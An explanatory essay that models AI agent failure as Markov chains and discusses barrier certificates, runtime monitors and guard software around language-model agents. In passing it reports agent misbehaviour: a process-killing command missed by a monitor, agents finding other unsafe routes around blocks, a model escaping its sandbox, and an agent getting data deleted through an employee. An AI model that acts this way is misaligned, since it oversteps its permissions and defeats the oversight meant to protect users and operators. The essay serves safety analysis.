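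This is good evidence that developers can learn from failures, but weaker evidence that the overall failure rate is falling. The replays used situations that the developers already knew about and had designed the safeguards to handle. OpenAI also notes that a replay won't always lead the model to attempt the same action again, partly because of random sampling, so a clean replay could be luck. Several weeks is also a short time. If we treated each week as one trial, five clean weeks would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 45 per cent per week. Counting individual sessions would give a tighter limit, but OpenAI doesn't report how many there were.

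The replays also show that a kind of failure can persist after a fix, even if its consequences are milder. The new monitor missed, among other actions, a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. The model issued it because some searches had got stuck, but the command timed out before it could run. OpenAI rated this as low severity, which is reasonable for a research machine, but the outcome depended partly on luck, and the same command would be more serious on a hospital's server.

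A fix may also fail to last because an update changes the map but usually not the rest of the state. If an agent has a harmful instruction in its saved notes, replacing the model leaves the instruction in place. The new model may ignore it or follow it more diligently than the old one did. A developer who wants to remove the failure has to repair the notes as well as the model.

Both tendencies can operate at once. Suppose the risk from old flaws starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year as developers find and fix them, while new features add a steady 0.1 per cent a year. By the fifth year, the new features account for most of the risk. The probability of a century without failure is about 89 per cent, compared with 98 per cent if there were only the old flaws. Over infinite time, the steady 0.1 per cent makes failure certain, whereas the old flaws alone would still leave about a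 98 per cent chance of never failing.

People who run large software services often find that the risk is highest just after a change, when new code first runs under real conditions. If a system gets through its first days, the risk may drop to almost nothing. This is reassuring for a system that nobody changes again, but much less so for one that is updated regularly, because every release starts a new risky period. If a system has two releases a year, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in its first few days, it has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century without one, the same as with a constant risk of 1 per cent a year. For the sum in Lévy's lemma to be finite, the releases would have to become safer and safer, or stop. If they stopped, the remaining risk would also have to keep shrinking, because even a constant risk of one in a million per year gives an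 infinite sum.

A more pessimistic argument applies to systems that change themselves, for example by rewriting their own code or learning from what they encounter. Small errors might accumulate until the system is no longer safe, even if no single update is responsible. The usual reply is that engineers can correct errors faster than they arise. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value. If each copy is wrong with probability 10⁻⁴, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With five copies, that probability falls to about 10⁻¹¹.

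That reply refutes the claim that errors must build up. But it doesn't make the sum finite, because a fixed number of copies leaves a fixed failure rate, however small. To make the sum finite, the engineers would have to keep increasing the protection. Adding two copies every year, for instance, would shrink the rate by a roughly constant factor each time.

More copies also help only against errors that strike them independently, and only if somebody has thought to protect the part that fails. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The MAX was already under much closer scrutiny after two crashes involving its flight-control software, but neither crash had anything to do with bolts. Similarly, keeping five copies of an AI agent's stored data might protect it from random corruption, but a mistaken instruction copied correctly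 into all five could continue to do damage.

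## Catastrophes that end the deployment

Developers can fix a system after a failure only if both they and the system survive it. An agent might destroy its own weights and every copy of them, or a company might permanently withdraw a product after one disaster. The most extreme case is irrecoverable harm, which Taleb and colleagues call ruin. Failures like these can't recur, because each one ends the deployment.

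Version G of the toy system is version A with an eleventh state, "off". State 7, the failure, now leads to off instead of to 8, and off leads only to itself, which makes it an absorbing state. A system that starts at 0 fails at step 7 and never works again.

The system can't return to any running state, so every finite measure that the map preserves assigns the running states zero weight, as with the failure in version D. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument from recurrence therefore can't both be true. We could include the off state in the failure set, and the theorem would then apply, but only because a system that is off stays off at every step.

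Premise 4, that the system has already failed, is also false for any system still running. Its log will contain no failure of this kind, however dangerous the system is. The useful question is how long the system will run before its first failure.

Whether a failure is absorbing depends partly on what people do next. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use a model with four states: working properly, internal error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A train that breaks down and halts has failed safely, and the operator can take it out of service. Even after a crash, a railway can revise its signalling and run trains again. But they point out that this kind of recovery does not directly apply to existential or irreversible risks.

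### A chain with three states

A simple model in which failure is permanent has three states: normal, degraded and failed. An agent might be degraded because its saved notes contain a harmful instruction, and return to normal when somebody deletes the instruction. The table gives made-up probabilities for each week.

| State this week | Normal next week | Degraded next week | Failed next week |
|---|---|---|---|
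| Normal | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Degraded | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| Failed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Failure is certain in the long run, because from either running state there is at least a 0.5 per cent chance of failing within two weeks. To find the mean time to failure, let N be the mean number of weeks from the normal state and D the mean from the degraded state. One week passes, and then the system continues from wherever it has landed, so

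N = 1 + 0.9N + 0.1D

D = 1 + 0.36N + 0.59D

The first equation gives N = D + 10. Substituting this into the second gives D = 92, so N = 102. Starting in the degraded state shortens the expected time to catastrophe by only ten weeks, because the system often recovers.

The weekly failure rate approaches 1 per cent whether the system starts out normal or degraded. If it starts out normal, the rate is zero in the first week, then 0.5 per cent, 0.75 per cent and 0.87 per cent, and it reaches 0.998 per cent by the tenth week. If it starts out degraded, the rate begins at 5 per cent and falls from there.

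A falling failure rate can make a system look as if it is improving when it isn't. If a developer launched a thousand degraded copies, the failure rate among the survivors would fall by more than half within three weeks, even though the system's transition probabilities stayed the same. The rate would fall because many copies would recover, and those that stayed degraded would be the ones that failed.

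### Why the failure rate settles

After many weeks, a system that is still running has an 80 per cent chance of being normal and a 20 per cent chance of being degraded. One week later, the probabilities are 79.2 per cent normal, 19.8 per cent degraded and 1 per cent failed. Dividing the first two by the 99 per cent chance of survival gives 80 and 20 per cent again, so the proportions stay the same for as long as the system survives.

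This split is a quasi-stationary distribution, which means that the probabilities of the running states stay the same from step to step, given that the system has survived. It differs from the chain's stationary distribution, which puts all its weight on the failed state. The failure rate is constant because a fifth of the survivors are always degraded and 5 per cent of those fail each week, so 1 per cent of all survivors fail each week.

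Méléard and Villemonais (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*, survey the theory, which biologists use for populations that will eventually die out. They prove that a process that starts from a quasi-stationary distribution has an exponentially distributed lifetime. If a process approaches such a distribution, its death rate levels off. Demographers call this a mortality plateau, because human death rates stop rising so steeply at very advanced ages. *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) covers finite chains that move in discrete steps. Such a chain has exactly one quasi-stationary distribution if it can get from any running state to any other.

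The plateau is useful only if the system reaches it well before failing. Méléard and Villemonais simulate a population whose size varies between 1 and 100 until a catastrophe wipes it out. When the catastrophe rate is 0.001 per unit of time, the population comes close to its quasi-stationary distribution while its survival probability is still almost 1. When the rate is 0.5, the chance of surviving long enough to come equally close is about 3 in 10 million. The three-state chain resembles the first case because its distance from the plateau roughly halves every week and it takes about a hundred weeks to fail.

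With infinitely many states, there may be no plateau. Méléard and Villemonais give the example of a population whose members each have a random number of children, one on average. It is certain to die out, but the mean time to extinction is infinite and no quasi-stationary distribution exists. An agent whose log grows without limit also has infinitely many states, so we can't assume that its failure rate settles.

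The logs of a running system contain no fatal failures, but they can contain near misses. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest looking for these and other early warnings when a system is too important to be allowed to fail. In the three-state chain, a long-running system is degraded in about one week out of five. Developers who noticed this and had a good estimate of the 5 per cent failure rate of degraded systems could work out the 1 per cent rate without waiting for a disaster, though the 5 per cent would be hard to estimate.

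### Robots that eventually fall

Roboticists have long worked with machines that are certain to fail eventually. *Metastable Walking Machines* (Byl and Tedrake, 2009) studies simple walking machines on randomly uneven ground. A bad enough stretch of ground can always make these machines fall, so they don't meet the strict conditions for stable walking, yet they can walk for very long periods. Byl and Tedrake call such walking metastable. They designed a controller to maximise the mean time to the first fall instead of trying to rule falls out.

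*Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, by Steinhardt and Tedrake, describes a rimless wheel, a hub with spokes for legs that rolls down a slope. The slope varies randomly from step to step, with a mean of 8° and a standard deviation of 1.5°. The wheel fails if it stops rolling, which takes 643,600 steps on average, or about 3.7 days at two steps a second. A more cautious calculation counts every slope below about 3.9° as a failure, since a wheel on a constant slope that shallow might stop. This gives a lower bound of only 313 steps on the mean. The wheel lasts about two thousand times longer, presumably because its momentum carries it over most shallow patches.

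*Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) applies the analysis we used for the three-state chain to two-legged walking controlled by neural networks. The method divides the possible states into a mesh, estimates the probability of moving from each mesh state to every other, and calculates the mean time to a fall, which it treats as an absorbing state. We could not build a table of these probabilities for a language model, because it has far too many states.

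Steinhardt and Tedrake argue that if disturbances have no upper limit and a machine is stable only near its target, worst-case guarantees are inappropriate, because the machine will eventually fail with probability one. They instead limit the probability of failure over a fixed period. Their method needs a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 on failure. If B rises by at most c per step on average while the system is running, the probability of failure within T steps is at most

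B(starting state) + cT

For the three-state chain, let B be 0 for normal, 10/102 for degraded and 1 for failed. From either running state, B rises by exactly 1/102 a week on average. A system that starts out normal therefore has at most a T/102 chance of failing within T weeks. For ten weeks the bound is 9.8 per cent, and the true probability is 7.7 per cent. The bound reaches 1 at 102 weeks and is uninformative from then on.

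Steinhardt and Tedrake used this method on a simulated pendulum kept upright by a controller. They proved that, for a fairly wide range of starting positions, the pendulum has less than a one in a thousand chance of tilting more than 30° within an hour. For the best starting positions, the true probability was probably closer to one in ten billion. A bound this pessimistic is still good enough for an engineer who wants 99 per cent reliability for an hour, but it would be much less useful to a developer who wants a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per query.

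### What a proof of never failing looks like

For a deterministic system, such a proof consists of a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes every failure, and is closed under the map. The ring of states 0 to 4 in version B is an example. If the system never fails, such a set always exists, because the states on its orbit form one. The hard part is describing the set and checking that it is closed.

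*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro et al., 2026) defines the largest such set for systems with randomness. It contains every state from which the system avoids failure forever with probability one. In a finite system, we can find this set by removing the failure states, then removing every state that could move to a removed state, and repeating the second step until there are no more states to remove. In version D, where state 6 leads to 0, this removes only state 7. In the three-state chain, it removes failed, then degraded, then normal, so the set is empty.

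Some random systems have a chance of failing but also a chance of never failing. For these, we can use the same kind of function B, with the stricter condition that it never rises on average. Such a function is called a barrier certificate. As Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, it must satisfy three conditions:

- B is never negative.
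- B is at least 1 on every failure.
- From any running state, the expected value of B at the next step is no higher than its current value.

The probability of ever failing is then at most the value of B at the starting state.

The proof freezes the system at the moment it fails. The expected value of B after T steps is then at most its starting value. It is also at least the probability of having failed by then, because B is at least 1 in a failed system and is never negative. So the probability of failure within T steps is at most the starting value. This holds for every T, so the probability of ever failing has the same bound. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which also implies that a player who starts with £1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching £100.

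The original three-state chain can't have a certificate that starts below 1, because it is certain to fail. Suppose the company adds a safeguard. Each week, a degraded agent now has a 45 per cent chance of being switched permanently to read-only access, with which it can't delete anything. It still has a 5 per cent chance of failing, and otherwise it recovers or stays degraded. Let B be 0.1 for normal and degraded, 0 for read-only and 1 for failed. From the degraded state, the expected value next week is

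0.50 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.1

From the normal state it is also 0.1. All three conditions hold, so the probability of ever failing is at most 10 per cent, even if the agent runs forever.

A certificate doesn't have to be exact. If B were 0.2 in both the normal and degraded states, the expected value from degraded would be 0.15, which is also allowed, and the bound would be 20 per cent. If B were 0.05 in both states, the expected value from degraded would rise to 0.075, so B would not be a certificate.

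The safeguard works by giving up most of the agent's usefulness, since the agent has a 90 per cent chance of ending up read-only. Any system with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities faces a similar trade-off. It will eventually fail with probability one unless it has some chance of reaching a set of states from which failure is impossible.

These proofs can contain mathematical errors. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (Clark and Fan, 2023) uses a toy counterexample to disprove a 2021 theorem that systems meeting a certain barrier condition are safe with probability one. The paper also gives a modified condition that does guarantee safety.

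### Certificates for neural controllers

Researchers can now train a neural network to control a machine and produce a proof about its behaviour at the same time. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) reports doing this for a simulated four-rotor drone whose state consists of ten numbers. Training took under ten minutes and produced a controller and a verified region of states in which different flight paths converge. The proof covers every state in the region, including untested ones.

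Many learned certificates satisfy their conditions on most, but not all, of the states that researchers check. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026), a learned barrier for a quadrotor avoiding obstacles met its condition on 99.1 per cent of the checked states near hovering and on at least 99.9 per cent elsewhere. With an additional safety check and an emergency brake, the quadrotor had no collisions in 576 simulated runs. Without the check, it collided in five. A condition that holds almost everywhere is good engineering evidence, but Ville's inequality applies only if the condition holds at every state the system can reach.

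The proofs also become harder as systems grow. According to Abate and colleagues, existing methods for finding certificates don't scale well to large or continuous state spaces. They propose deriving certificates from the scores that reinforcement learning assigns to states, and have tested this on small grid worlds. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds the conditions a certificate must meet into its training, partly because one common method of checking them can require much more computation as the network gets wider or deeper.

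A certificate can also become invalid if the world changes, so Cao and colleagues monitor it while the system runs. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, grows when B rises and shrinks when B falls. If the certificate is valid, the score doesn't grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies again and the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 during a run. The monitor raises an alarm if it does. For example, 17 rises in a row would trigger the alarm if each increased the score by a fifth.

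Cao and colleagues tested such monitors on a robot policy that turns images and instructions into actions. The monitors took less than half a millisecond per step and, combined with a planned intervention after each alarm, reduced the number of unsafe runs. But an alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, and it may come too late to prevent the first failure.

### Why language models are harder

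A certificate for a language model would first need a definition of failure that a computer can check. For a drone, a collision is easy to define. Harmfulness has no complete formal definition, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *BEAVER*, so any proof applies only to the check the researchers choose. Getting a language model to write the definition doesn't solve this yet. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cite a benchmark on which only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

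The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that this number grows exponentially with input length, and that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every input. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token prompts. Testing them all would take 137 years at ChatGPT's volume of 2.5 billion queries a day.

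Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this by proving bounds for one prompt at a time. Their program explores the model's possible answers, starting with the most probable, and adds up the probabilities of those that pass the check and those that fail it. If the answers that pass have a total probability of 97 per cent, those that fail have 1 per cent and the rest are unresolved, the model passes with a probability between 97 and 99 per cent. This works on models with up to 70 billion weights. To bound the probability of a catastrophe, though, the program would have to leave no more than perhaps 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability unresolved, and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. The bounds also apply only to the prompt tested, and a deployed model will receive others.

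The most serious obstacle for an agent is its environment, because the third condition on B depends on everything that could happen next. Steinhardt and Tedrake could check this condition for a pendulum because they had equations for its motion and a model of the noise. Nobody has equations for the emails, websites and instructions that an agent like PocketOS's might encounter. Some of these may come from attackers, who would look for inputs that make B rise.

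Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of agents and found no system with a formally grounded safety guarantee for a whole task. The existing guarantees during operation cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study, agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, even though 94 per cent of unsafe actions were blocked, because they found other unsafe routes. This result may not hold elsewhere, but it illustrates why ensuring that the next step is safe doesn't ensure that later ones will be.

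Bloomfield and Rushby think proposals for guaranteed-safe AI are speculative and prefer to put simpler, well-understood software around the model as a guard. A guard can be small enough to prove things about. For example, PocketOS could use a database that refuses every deletion request from the agent, and someone could prove that no sequence of requests changes this rule. The proof wouldn't require understanding the model, but it would assume that the agent can affect the database only through requests. OpenAI's model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox shows how such an assumption can fail. The agent could also ask an employee to delete the data, and the employee might do it.
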